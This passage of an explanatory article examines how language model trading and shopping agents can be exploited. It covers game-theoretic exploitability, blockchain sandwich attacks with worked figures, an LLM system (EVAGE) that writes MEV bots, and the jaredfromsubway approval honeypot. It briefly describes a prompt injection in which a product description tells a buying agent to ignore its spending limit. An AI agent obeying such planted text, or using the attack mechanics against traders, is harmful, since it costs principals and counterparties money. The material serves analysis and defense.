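# Language model agents in markets full of adversarial automated counterparties

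## What it means for a trading agent to be exploited

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of text-trained neural network behind ChatGPT, to choose actions for someone. Some of these agents now shop, bargain, bid and trade. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its counterparty is whoever is on the other side of the trade, bid or negotiation. The counterparty may be a human, a shop's ordinary checkout page or another program. It may also be an optimizing opponent, a counterparty whose behavior somebody has searched for, trained or computed to gain the most from a particular agent or kind of agent.

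An agent's losses to an optimizing opponent can be hard to notice. The agent may follow its instructions, stay within budget and buy the right goods, yet still pay much more than it had to. Measuring that loss requires some economics, to establish what the trade was worth to each side, and some game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

Many products called "agents" do not trade on their own. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security problems in agent commerce, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as software that runs on one or more language models, holds money or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions without a person approving each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and other agents. This excludes chatbots that only give financial advice, tools that wait for a human to confirm,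 and older trading bots that follow fixed rules. Fixed-rule bots also lose money to optimizing opponents, but evidence about them does not necessarily apply to language models. The survey also grades autonomy. At level 0, the agent only advises. At level 1, it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. At level 2, it acts across a broad range while people review its work from time to time. At level 3, it runs a whole portfolio, and people set only the goals and constraints.

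### Where such agents already trade

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research the company commissioned with the data firm Artemis, divides the field into two categories. In "macro commerce", an agent buys things such as flights or subscriptions for a person at ordinary consumer prices. In "micro commerce", one piece of software pays another, often less than a cent, for a data query or computing time.

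The infrastructure for consumer shopping agents is far more developed than their use. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a year in which large retailers rebuilt their sites for AI assistants. Target's customers can buy through ChatGPT, and Walmart has a partnership with Google's Gemini assistant. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that connects to the major card networks and lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets. Sales remain small but are growing fast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, reports that the chief executive of the marketing company Accenture Song put agents' share of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 at less than 1% and said it could reach 10% the next year. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents completed 197 times as many orders on the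 company's own merchant network as in the 2025 peak season, though a multiple that large is only possible from a tiny base.

The very large numbers quoted for agent payments come from micro commerce, and mostly from one protocol. The crypto company Coinbase introduced this protocol, x402, in May 2025 to build payment into ordinary web requests. The server answers a request with a price, the buying program sends back a signed authorization, and an intermediary (the "facilitator") puts the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. A developer has usually filled the program's wallet in advance with a stablecoin, a token pegged to the dollar, and nobody approves the individual payments. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) reports, without giving a source, that autonomous agents had completed over 140 million on-chain payments worth 43 million dollars by early 2026, or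 about 31 cents each. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a similar count from the analytics firm Chainalysis, of 138 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026, with more than 87% of them under ten cents.

Even 43 million dollars is probably far too high an estimate of what agents buy. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth 44.1 million dollars, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of these payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a provably closed loop. Another 64% moved between wallets in the same linked cluster, which may be fakery or a payment platform's internal bookkeeping. Facilitators cover the fees, so an operator can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. Only 187,861 dollars demonstrably reached a service that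 the researchers could name, and at most 20.3 million dollars could be genuine.

A real payment may still come from a simple script rather than an agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, starts with $52.7 million of x402 payments across three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with few buyers leaves $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, looks like the work of agents. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents with a single repetitive job, because they treat a payer who always pays the same amount as a script.

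These payments also involve little haggling. Ling and colleagues describe fixed-price micropayments as the norm, and found x402's one dynamic-pricing option almost unused. The sums are tiny. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million payments totaling 639,049 dollars in a 30-day sample collected in August 2026. A counterparty can cheat a program that pays five cents for a data query, but has little room to outbargain it.

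One would expect investment agents to face the most hostile counterparties, and their advertising is also the most exaggerated. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects and examined ten investment agents closely, favoring the largest of each type. Three actively traded pooled funds, two followed passive strategies, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten published wallet addresses, which revealed their transactions but not whether software or a person had initiated them. Core contributors to ElizaOS, one of the two main frameworks for building such agents, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

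The same study reports that 925,323 holders of tokens from eleven agent platforms had together lost 191.7 million dollars as of February 2026. They had bought the projects' own tokens, which fell by 93% on average from their peaks, so their loss should not count as exploitation of the agents. Yu and colleagues found little connection between token prices and the funds that the projects managed, and those funds still showed a paper gain of 34.3 million dollars.

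### What a trade is worth to each side

Suppose a seller paid 60 dollars for an item that is worth 100 dollars to a buyer. Any price between the two leaves both better off. The difference of 40 dollars is the surplus, and the price determines how it is split. At 70 dollars, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10. A party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept, here 100 dollars for the buyer and 60 for the seller.

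At a price of 95, the buyer gains 5 and the seller gains 35. The purchase is still worthwhile for the buyer, and a log of the agent's work would record a completed task, but the agent has kept only an eighth of the surplus when it could have kept three quarters. The rate of completed deals is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. A spending limit of the kind OpenAI's Wallet offers does not help much, because a limit of 100, for example, blocks a price of 101 but allows 99.

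Reservation prices are normally private. A seller who does not know that the agent's reservation price is 100 has to guess how far to push, and risks losing the sale by asking too much. Most of that risk disappears if the seller can learn the price, or how the agent behaves as offers approach it.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule for playing, including any use of chance. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy. When two strategies are best responses to each other, they form an equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs.

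Equilibrium has a special meaning in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with finitely many moves each player has a strategy that secures a certain average result, the value of the game, no matter what the opponent does. That gives a natural zero point for measuring weakness. The exploitability of a strategy is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it beyond what the opponent would gain against equilibrium play:

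E(s) = max over t of u(t, s) − v

Here s is the strategy being evaluated, u(t, s) is the opponent's average payoff from playing t against s, and v is the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The maximum is over all strategies available to the opponent. E(s) is zero if s is an equilibrium strategy and positive if the opponent can average more than v against s.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Let a win count as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent's average payoffs are as follows:

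- always paper: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25
- always rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0
- always scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every round. In equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time and average 0, so the rock-heavy player's exploitability is 0.25 per round. At a dollar a round, that player can expect to lose 250 dollars over a thousand rounds against the best response.

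The rock-heavy player loses nothing on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, and makes money against one who favors scissors. An agent can therefore have a long record of decent results and still have a serious weakness that no opponent has yet looked for. Randomizing is not enough to fix this, because the rock-heavy player already randomizes, but with uneven odds. The opponent who always plays paper also takes a risk, since anyone who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

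An opponent has to learn an agent's strategy before it can compute a best response to it. Ye and colleagues model this for a program that trades on price gaps between blockchains. The attackers seek maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit from choosing which transactions go through and in what order. The program checks prices at fixed intervals and trades a fixed amount whenever the gap passes a fixed threshold. An attacker records its past trades and tries to predict when the next one will come and on which blockchain it will start. Ye and colleagues argue that if the program is fully deterministic, the probability of a correct prediction approaches 1 as the record grows. Their argument is theoretical and covers a fixed formula, not a language model.

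A language model agent is less regular than that, since its wording and timing vary and its developer may replace the model at any time. But it has a weakness that a private trading formula does not, because thousands of customers may use the same commercial model. A seller who guesses which model buyers are using can rent it and practice against it for as long as they like before meeting a real buyer.

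### Skill, tuning and hijacking

Consider again the buying agent to whom the item is worth 100, and three sellers who each leave it worse off.

A skilled seller might get 85 from the agent where an average one gets 75. The agent has then lost to a better negotiator, one that reads offers well, concedes slowly, and would do about as well against most other buyers.

A tuned seller has run many trial conversations with this buyer agent and found that it accepts any price below $100 once the seller has come down by a tenth. The seller therefore opens at $110 and makes a planned concession to $99, leaving the buyer with $1 of the $40 surplus. The same script earns nothing against a buyer who walks away on seeing $110. The practical sign of tuning is that the seller's advantage shrinks or vanishes when a different buyer replaces the agent.

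A third seller hides a line in the product description telling the agent to ignore its limit and pay 150, and the agent obeys. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's text in the same input, and may fail to tell them apart.

The tuned seller, by contrast, made two ordinary offers and gave no instructions, so a filter for planted commands would have found nothing to remove. Mao and colleagues likewise list prompt injection and strategic manipulation by other agents as separate weaknesses. The first arises because the agent is a language model, and the second because it takes part in a market. An opponent with enough freedom of wording could still combine the two.

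Agents also do badly when nobody is trying to exploit them. Visa sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Wahba reports that many of the agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask. A bad outcome is evidence of exploitation only if the agent does better against counterparties who have not studied it. For the same reason, a bargaining experiment between two language models measures their relative skill rather than exploitation, unless somebody has optimized one against the other.

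### Why bargaining has no single safe strategy

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability does equally well on average against any opponent. Bargaining has no equivalent strategy because it is not zero-sum. For example, two sides might have 40 dollars to share if they agree and nothing if they do not.

In a simplified version of the problem, a buyer and a seller each write down a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no trade. Suppose both write 70. With a lower price the buyer would lose the trade, and with a higher one it would pay more, so 70 is the buyer's best response. By the same reasoning, it is also the seller's. The pair is an equilibrium, but so is any other pair of matching prices between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, such as 61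 and 61 or 99 and 99. We therefore learn very little about how well the buyer will do from knowing that its strategy is part of an equilibrium.

Strategies from different equilibria can also do badly against each other. A buyer who writes 65 and a seller who writes 95 are each following a strategy that is part of some equilibrium, but together they lose the whole surplus. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy of one player does equally well against any equilibrium strategy of the other.

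The most the buyer can guarantee against every seller is a gain of zero, because a seller may refuse to sell. An agent that never pays more than 100 achieves this guarantee, but so does one that never buys anything.

A buyer that adapts to its opponent can still be exploited. Suppose an item is worth 100 dollars to the buyer and costs the seller 60. A buyer that always makes its best response to the seller's offer will accept any price under 100 rather than lose the deal, so a seller who knows this can commit to 99 and keep 39 of the 40 dollars of surplus. A buyer that refuses to go above 80 is safe from that seller and keeps at least 20 dollars in every deal it makes, but it loses every sale where the seller's cost is 85 or where an equally stubborn seller holds out for more than 80. Since the buyer cannot see the seller's cost, it often cannot tell a bluff from a true limit, and how stubborn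 it should be depends on which sellers it will meet.

The exploitability formula is also hard to apply here, because there is no longer a single value v to subtract. A seller who gets $99 has extracted $29 too much if the baseline is a price of $70, but only $19 too much if the baseline is an even split at $80. The opponent's gain also no longer equals the agent's loss, since a seller who pushes too hard and loses the deal hurts both sides. A claim that a bargaining agent is exploitable by a certain number of dollars therefore means little without a baseline and a count of failed deals.

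## Bots that reorder blockchain trades

A blockchain exchange sets its price by a public formula, so anyone can work out what a trade would have cost without interference, a baseline that bargaining lacks. The interference comes from searchers, who run bots that look for MEV, the profit from ordering transactions. Some of what searchers do need not hurt other traders, such as buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. Their most direct way of taking money from another trader is the sandwich attack, in which the bot buys just before the victim does, raising the price the victim pays, and sells just after.

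A searcher is a narrow kind of optimizing opponent, a bot that computes the most profitable response to one particular order. The attack works the same way whether the order comes from a person, a script or a language model.

### How an order becomes visible

A wallet or trading program writes and signs an order, a relay service passes it on, and a block producer places it in a block, a batch of transactions that the chain executes together. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. Until an ordinary order is included in a block, it sits in the mempool, a public waiting area that any computer on the network can read. The order shows which token the trader is selling, how much of it, and the minimum the trader will accept in return.

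Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EVAGE*, describe what a sandwich bot does with this information:

1. It spots a large pending purchase and calculates how far that purchase will push up the price.
2. It chooses the size of its own first purchase, and weighs the risk that the victim's order fails or that a rival bot gets there first.
3. It sends a "bundle" to a block builder, a specialist that assembles blocks. The bundle contains the bot's purchase, the victim's order and the bot's sale, in that sequence, and offers the builder a share of the profit.
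4. The builder includes all three transactions in that order, or none of them.

The fourth step removed most of the attacker's risk. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) explains that earlier bots could only bid for a good position by offering higher fees, with no guarantee that their two trades would land on either side of the victim's.

### A sandwich attack in numbers

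Most blockchain exchanges are automated market makers, programs that hold a pool of two tokens and trade with anyone at a price that depends on what the pool contains. In a common design, the product of the two reserves stays constant. If a pool holds x of one token and y of another, and a trader pays in an amount Δx, then without fees the trader receives

Δy = y × Δx / (x + Δx)

Every purchase leaves less of the purchased token in the pool and so raises its price for the next buyer.

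Take a pool of 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and 3,000,000 USDC (a dollar stablecoin), which puts the price at about 3,000 USDC per ETH. A trader who spends 30,000 USDC would normally receive 9.90 ETH. An attacker sees the order and spends 60,000 USDC first:

| Step | ETH in pool | USDC in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000.00 | 3,000,000 | |
| Attacker spends 60,000 USDC | 980.39 | 3,060,000 | 19.61 ETH |
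| Victim spends 30,000 USDC | 970.87 | 3,090,000 | 9.52 ETH |
| Attacker sells 19.61 ETH | 990.48 | 3,028,830 | 61,170 USDC |

The victim gets 9.52 ETH, almost 4% less than without the attack, and the attacker gains about 1,170 USDC. The pool ends up with 0.38 ETH more and 1,170 USDC less than it would have without the attack. These two amounts are worth the same at the closing price, so the attacker's whole gain comes from the victim.

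The victim can limit the damage with a slippage tolerance, the largest worsening of the price that an order will accept before it cancels. With a tolerance of 1%, the order goes through only if it yields at least 0.99 × 9.90, or 9.80 ETH. If the attacker spends an amount a first, the victim receives

3,000,000,000 × 30,000 / ((3,000,000 + a) × (3,030,000 + a))

This falls to 9.80 ETH when a, the attacker's first purchase, is about 15,200 USDC. A larger purchase would cancel the victim's order and leave the attacker nothing to profit from. At 15,200 USDC, the attacker gains only about 300 USDC.

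A slippage tolerance is in effect a published reservation price, and a searcher can push the victim exactly to it.

Exchange fees also protect the victim, because the attacker pays them twice. Heimbach and Wattenhofer give the fee on Uniswap, the largest of these exchanges when they wrote, as 0.3% per trade. At that fee, a sandwich in the example pool is profitable only if the victim spends more than about 9,000 USDC, even before network charges. Agents' x402 micropayments are not exposed to sandwich attacks, because they involve no pool price for an attacker to move.

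### How much traders lose

Traders lost an estimated 60 million dollars to sandwich attacks on Ethereum from November 2024 to October 2025. Such totals depend heavily on how analysts value obscure tokens. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an article on the Flashbots forum, examined a month of dashboard figures in March 2026. It found that three attacks accounted for about 99% of the profit shown for bots and 78% of the losses shown for users, although hardly any money had changed hands in them. Flashbots is a company that runs one of the private order channels described below.

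In one of the three cases, a user swapped $1.44 of ETH for a little-known token and lost at most that amount, but the dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million. The token's contract charged a 90% fee on every trade. The dashboard missed this fee, so it credited the attacker with valuable tokens that the attacker never received.

Correcting the three cases lowers the average loss per sandwiched trade from roughly $98 to $22. About $1.3 million in losses would remain for the month, based on the article's percentages. Flashbots has an interest in presenting Ethereum trading as safe, but the article names the transactions, so anyone can check them on the chain. One distorted month does not show that the yearly estimate is wrong by a similar factor, but a large total needs to be checked for outliers before anyone relies on it.

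### Private channels

The obvious defense is to keep an order out of the public mempool by sending it straight to block builders through a private channel. According to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, 85% of trades on Ethereum's exchanges and 95% of their volume are now sent this way.

Bots still attack private orders. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, found 2,932 sandwiches on private orders in November and December 2024, which cost the victims about 409,000 dollars. One address was hit 28 times. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, searched three years of data up to June 2026 and found 30,607 such attacks on Ethereum. Seven bots carried them out, and their code and history point to a single operator, who kept about 255,000 dollars after fees. The two counts are hard to compare because the later study included only bots with at least 100 sandwiches,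 most of them profitable, and so left out occasional attackers.

Heimbach and colleagues suspect that attackers learn of private orders through order-flow auctions, and found no sign that particular block builders were responsible. Order-flow auctions are a type of private channel that shows orders to searchers, who bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards. The user gets part of the winning bid, and the auction rejects bids that would harm the user. However, searchers still see part of the order, and some auctions reveal all of it to approved members.

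Others hide part of the information, but searchers can combine what two auctions disclose. MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys, while MEV-Share publishes a hash of each order, a code computed from its contents. If a user sends an order to both, a searcher can hash the entries from MEVBlocker and identify the real order by finding the one that matches a hash on MEV-Share. Of the victims on Ethereum, 62.7% appeared in the records of at least one auction. This is circumstantial evidence, since the attackers may have found the orders elsewhere.

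A private order can also become public by accident. Ethereum occasionally discards a block that arrived too late, after the network has seen its contents. Heimbach and colleagues linked another 2,576 sandwich attacks to private orders revealed by discarded blocks.

The losses are far larger on Solana, a separate blockchain that has no public mempool and forwards each order to a few upcoming block producers. The same study counted 28.0 million sandwiches there, which earned the attackers 345 million dollars after fees. The attacks first clustered around certain block producers. After several rounds of sanctions against those producers, the victims clustered among the users of a few trading applications. After an anti-front-running flag became available, attackers sandwiched 21.5 million orders from users of one of these applications, Axiom, which had set the flag on 98.5% of them. The flag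 applies to only one submission route, and most of the attacks seem to have used another.

### Second-layer chains

Agents make many of their transactions on second-layer chains, which execute transactions cheaply and periodically record the results on Ethereum. The x402 payments counted earlier took place on one of these chains, Base. A single operator, the sequencer, orders the transactions on such a chain and keeps the queue private. There is usually no market for bundles either, so an attacker has to submit two separate trades and hope they land on either side of the victim's.

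Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, put the chance of that at 5% to 20%. They examined trades on five second-layer chains from January to September 2025 and concluded that about 95% of the patterns that looked like sandwiches were something else, mostly ordinary arbitrage. The median pattern lost money for the supposed attacker.

Part of this analysis relies on an approximation that appears to be wrong. The approximation implies that an attacker does best by spending half as much as the victim and loses money by spending twice as much. But under the exact formula, an attacker who spends twice as much in the fee-free pool above gains 1,170 USDC. Gogol and colleagues use the same approximation to estimate profits, so the negative returns they report are weak evidence. Their other observations are stronger evidence. On every chain, the supposed attacker's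 first and last trades differed in size by more than a tenth in at least three quarters of cases, whereas a real sandwich attacker sells roughly the amount they bought.

Heimbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding up the tokens each bot paid and received. In three years they found no persistent sandwich bots on Arbitrum, one of the largest second-layer chains. They found 1,889 attacks on Base, worth about $2,400 after fees. One group of these attacks coincided with a software fault in August 2023 that exposed pending orders.

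Searchers on these chains now send large numbers of speculative transactions, which check for a profitable trade and do nothing if they find none. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) calculate that 37% of all transactions on Base between September 2023 and July 2025 had no effect beyond the payment of a fee, and they attribute most of these to such speculation. The bots also bid up transaction fees for ordinary traders.

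### Predicting an order instead of reading it

An attacker who can predict the next order does not need to see it. To test how well such prediction works, Ye and colleagues simulated their program that trades on price gaps between blockchains. It traded roughly every ten periods in amounts of about 10,000. The attacker used the median interval between the program's last 20 trades to predict when the next would come, and the most frequent route among them to predict which pair of chains it would use.

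The attacker correctly identified both the timing and the route of the unmodified program's trades every time. Ye and colleagues then added random variation to the timing, size and route, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's success rate fell to 54.2% at a moderate setting of 0.4 and to 7.6% at full randomization. Routes were harder to disguise than timing. At the moderate setting, the attacker still identified the route 83.5% of the time and the timing 64.0% of the time.

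Ye and colleagues simulated the agent with a coded rule and did not test a language model. Their attacker also did not really optimize against the agent. It forecast with medians and majority votes, and a more sophisticated forecaster might do better, which would make the figures for the randomized agent too reassuring. Even with a correct forecast, the searcher still has to land both trades in the right places for the attack to work.

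Prediction has worked at least once with real money. Heimbach and colleagues report that in February 2025, a bot on Base attacked three wallets that sold a similar amount of ETH for a different token about every two minutes. The bot bought and sold in neighboring blocks, apparently without seeing the wallets' orders in advance. It attempted 239 sandwiches, about half of which succeeded, and earned $206 before fees. The paper describes the wallets' behavior as a scripted loop, and nothing suggests that a language model controlled them.

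Agents that move money between chains give attackers more notice. Ye and colleagues point out that the transfer is visible on the first chain before the money arrives on the second, so an attacker can buy on the second chain in the meantime. They cite an average delay of 242 seconds for traders who transfer funds, compared with 9 seconds for those who already hold funds on both chains.

### Have language model agents lost money this way?

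Several writers argue that language model agents are likely to be easy targets for these bots. Mao and colleagues reason that agents may lack specialized bots' ability to monitor and evade threats. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, warns that an agent could fall victim to MEV before any human has time to intervene. Neither survey measures such losses.

*The $50M Quarterly Tax No One Is Measuring*, a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells access to blockchains, gives an unsupported estimate that on-chain agents lose more than $50 million a quarter. The post assumes that agents lose 2% to 4% of what they trade, but it never states how much they trade. At those rates, they would have to trade at least $1.25 billion a quarter to lose that much. The post also acknowledges that no dashboard tracks the losses.

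The most detailed public record of language model agents trading real money comes from a tournament called DX Terminal Pro. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,505 agents traded 12 joke tokens on the Base blockchain for 21 days in February and March 2026. All of them ran on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The median agent finished with 49% of its starting value, and only 16.2% made a profit.

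Sandwich attacks probably had little effect on the agents' results in the tournament. Barton and colleagues do not report any losses to them, and find that the agents tended to buy tokens that had already risen in price. Every trade also carried a 2.3% fee, which comes to about $460,000 on a volume of about $20 million. Heimbach and colleagues detected bursts of sandwiching on Base in August 2023, around February 2025 and from April 2026, none of which overlaps with the tournament. The market was also closed to direct human trading, so the result is weak evidence of how the same agents would fare among searchers in an open market.

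The same paper offers some evidence that language model agents are hard to predict. In June 2026 the researchers showed several models each recorded market situation three times and required them to choose a trade. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of token or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. A searcher would find these agents much harder to anticipate than Ye and colleagues' fixed rule.

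Language model agents may be predictable as a group even when individual agents are not. On one day of the tournament, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The agents shared a model and a prompt template, and a searcher who knew both might be able to forecast what the group would buy, though nobody has tested this.

No public count of sandwich attacks shows how many victims were language model agents. Counting them would require a list of wallets that such agents are known to control, because a wallet address does not reveal who or what initiated a trade, as Yu and colleagues found in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. The tournament's organizers have that list for their own agents, and the tournament's trades are public. A similar record from an open market would let researchers count the sandwich attacks on agents there.

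### Protections and their costs

On Ethereum, a private channel is the natural default for an agent that makes large trades, because an order that nobody sees in advance is hard to sandwich. The agent's principal then has to trust the channel's operator and any searchers the channel admits. Auctions also add a delay, which Mao and colleagues put at 300 to 800 milliseconds. This hardly matters for a large purchase but rules out fast arbitrage.

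**A tight slippage tolerance** protects the trader even when the attacker can see every detail of the order, but a very tight limit may cause the order to fail because of ordinary price movements. The trader then pays a network fee anyway and has to try again, perhaps at a worse price. Heimbach and Wattenhofer criticize exchanges that suggest one fixed tolerance for every trade, since the right value depends on the size of the trade and the pool. They propose an algorithm that weighs the cost of an attack against the cost of a failed order. It beat Uniswap's suggested setting in all their tests, in some cases reducing the trader's expected cost by a factor of more than 100. Those tests predate the widespread use of private channels.

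For a language model agent, it also matters where the limit is enforced. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same tournament, describes a design in which users set a slippage tolerance and a maximum trade size outside the model. Software rejected any order that broke these limits, whatever reasons the model gave. This design protects users only if the limits they set are tight enough. The tournament allowed tolerances from 0.10% to 50%, and a 50% limit in an open market would let an attacker take half of what the victim should have received.

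An agent can randomly vary when and how much it trades, so that an attacker who relies on predicting its trades buys at the wrong time or in the wrong amount. The agent gives up some profit, because it misses short-lived opportunities and trades in less than ideal amounts. In Ye and colleagues' model, the cost of varying the trade size grows with the variance of the random changes, so small changes cost little but large ones quickly become expensive.

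The paper recommends a setting between 0.4 and 0.6 on its scale, partly because the curves for profit and protection cross there. But the two curves use different vertical scales, so the crossing point does not identify the best setting. Randomization also does not protect an order in the public mempool, where the attacker can read its time and size directly.

### Language models that write the searchers' bots

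Language models are also starting to do searchers' work. They are too slow to compete for individual trades, so Wen and colleagues built EVAGE to write and improve ordinary bots in advance. One agent coordinates three others, which collect market data, plan attacks and test the result. All four use OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The test software runs each attack on a copy of the blockchain from a past moment, and the agents cannot alter the outcome.

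EVAGE reproduced six known strategies from technical papers, and human experts checked the code. EVAGE then devised five variants, which earned between 1.02 and 15.97 times as much as the originals on blocks from February to August 2025. Each variant uses a known sequence of trades and searches more thoroughly for the most profitable amount to trade, so none is a new kind of attack.

EVAGE also adapted strategies to other types of exchange and other chains, for less than $60 in model usage. Wen and colleagues did not attempt sandwich attacks on Base because its private queue hides victims' orders.

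The earnings are upper bounds because the simulated attacker had unlimited money and no competitors, and the simulation left out searchers' payments to block builders. Even so, the basic sandwich strategy was profitable on only 2.4% of the candidate trades in Ethereum's constant-product pools. Victims' price limits also reduced profits. On the exchange Balancer, one variant bought so much that it usually pushed the price past the victim's limit, which canceled the victim's order and left only six profitable cases.

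EVAGE optimized against historical orders, and Wen and colleagues do not say whether any came from a language model. They also did not have it study one particular agent and exploit its habits. Its low cost still matters, because the weeks of expert work needed to adapt a bot have partly protected small markets and new chains from searchers. The bots are still rule-following programs that other people can study, and somebody drained one of the best known, jaredfromsubway, by feeding it false opportunities.

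## False opportunities built to attract automated traders

If a program trades whenever its rule shows a profit, an opponent can trap it by setting up a market that satisfies the rule and waiting for it to trade. The opponent doesn't need to send the program a message or touch its code. This is easy on a blockchain, where anyone can create a token, give it any name, open a pool for it and choose the starting price. Security researchers call such a trap a honeypot.

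### How jaredfromsubway lost 7.5 million dollars

In the best-documented honeypot, an attacker took about $7.5 million on June 20, 2026 from jaredfromsubway, a bot that itself exploits other traders through sandwich attacks. The bot has traded on Ethereum since early 2023 for an unidentified operator. Gizmodo cites a Cointelegraph Research estimate linking it to about 70% of sandwich attacks on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025.

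The trap relied on token approvals. A contract can take tokens from a wallet only if the wallet has approved it to spend up to a stated amount. Almost every trade on a blockchain exchange requires an approval, which stays open until the contract uses it up or the owner revokes it.

*JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, by the blockchain security firm CertiK, reports that the attacker deployed 131 bait tokens and eventually activated 66 of them. The attacker presented them as versions of dollar stablecoins and of WETH (Ethereum's currency in token form), each supposedly worth exactly one unit of the real asset. The attacker also created another token, fCAP, and opened pools that traded it against the bait tokens and against real WETH at mismatched prices.

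The first trade shows how the bait worked. One pool held 0.1 of a bait token and 0.1 fCAP, and another held 0.0860 fCAP and 0.1163 WETH. The bot exchanged 0.00739 WETH for the same amount of the bait token, swapped that for 0.00686 fCAP, and swapped the fCAP for 0.00857 WETH. It gained about 0.0012 WETH, or two dollars.

The bot put in 0.00739 WETH, the most profitable amount under the constant-product formula with a 0.3% fee on each swap. Whoever set the reserves could therefore have calculated the bot's trade in advance, and with it the size of the approval it would grant.

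In that first trade, the bait contract took the bot's WETH, which used up the approval. Nearly a day later, the attacker connected the bait tokens to a switch. When the switch was on, a contract handed over bait tokens without collecting the WETH, so the approval stayed open. The switch stayed on for only one block at a time, and the attacker paid to turn it on just before the bot's trade. According to CertiK, the bot never checked whether its approvals had been used and never revoked any that remained open.

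*The Predator Becomes the Prey*, by Blockaid, which sells protection against such approvals, reports that the bot's approvals rose from about 0.007 WETH to 0.6, 8.6, 10.1 and finally 92.16 WETH per contract. The bot granted 423 approvals in 42 transactions and kept earning small, real profits. In one round it received about 0.603 WETH for 0.602. The last round came six blocks, or a little over a minute, before the end.

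At 18:49 UTC, the attacker called a hidden withdrawal function on all 66 bait tokens in one transaction. The bot had granted approvals to 60 of them. The sweep took 1,474.58 WETH, about 2.87 million USDC and about 2.0 million USDT, another dollar stablecoin. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) summarizes a forensic report by the pseudonymous developer banteg. Banteg found 16 open approvals of about 92.16 WETH each, which together match the WETH taken.

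Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* reports that the operator then messaged the attacker on the blockchain, opening with "Well played" and asking for 2,150 ETH, about half the money, within 48 hours. Blockaid reports that nobody recovered any of the funds.

Some reports put the loss at $15 million. An X account using the bot's name repeated that figure and offered a $1 million bounty. The account had changed its username eight times and had previously promoted a token and a giveaway, and The Block considers it a likely impersonator. Protos calls the figure wrong. No security firm has traced a loss above about $7.5 million, which matches the total of the publicly visible transfers.

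Nothing published about the bot indicates that a language model made its decisions, and its exact trade sizes suggest that it followed fixed rules. The attacker does count as an optimizing opponent, because they built the trap for this particular bot and raised the amounts as the bot kept returning.

The case shows that an opponent who understands a bot's profit rule can manipulate the bot, even if the rule has made money for years. We cannot tell from it how a language model would have judged the same pools. But the bot lost its money through approvals left over from profitable trades, so a language model agent whose wallet software leaves approvals open has the same weakness, however well the model chooses its trades.

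### Real trades that create a false impression

The pools in the jaredfromsubway case held real WETH and paid real profits, and the prices the bot read were accurate. The deception concerned what the tokens were and why anyone was offering the trade.

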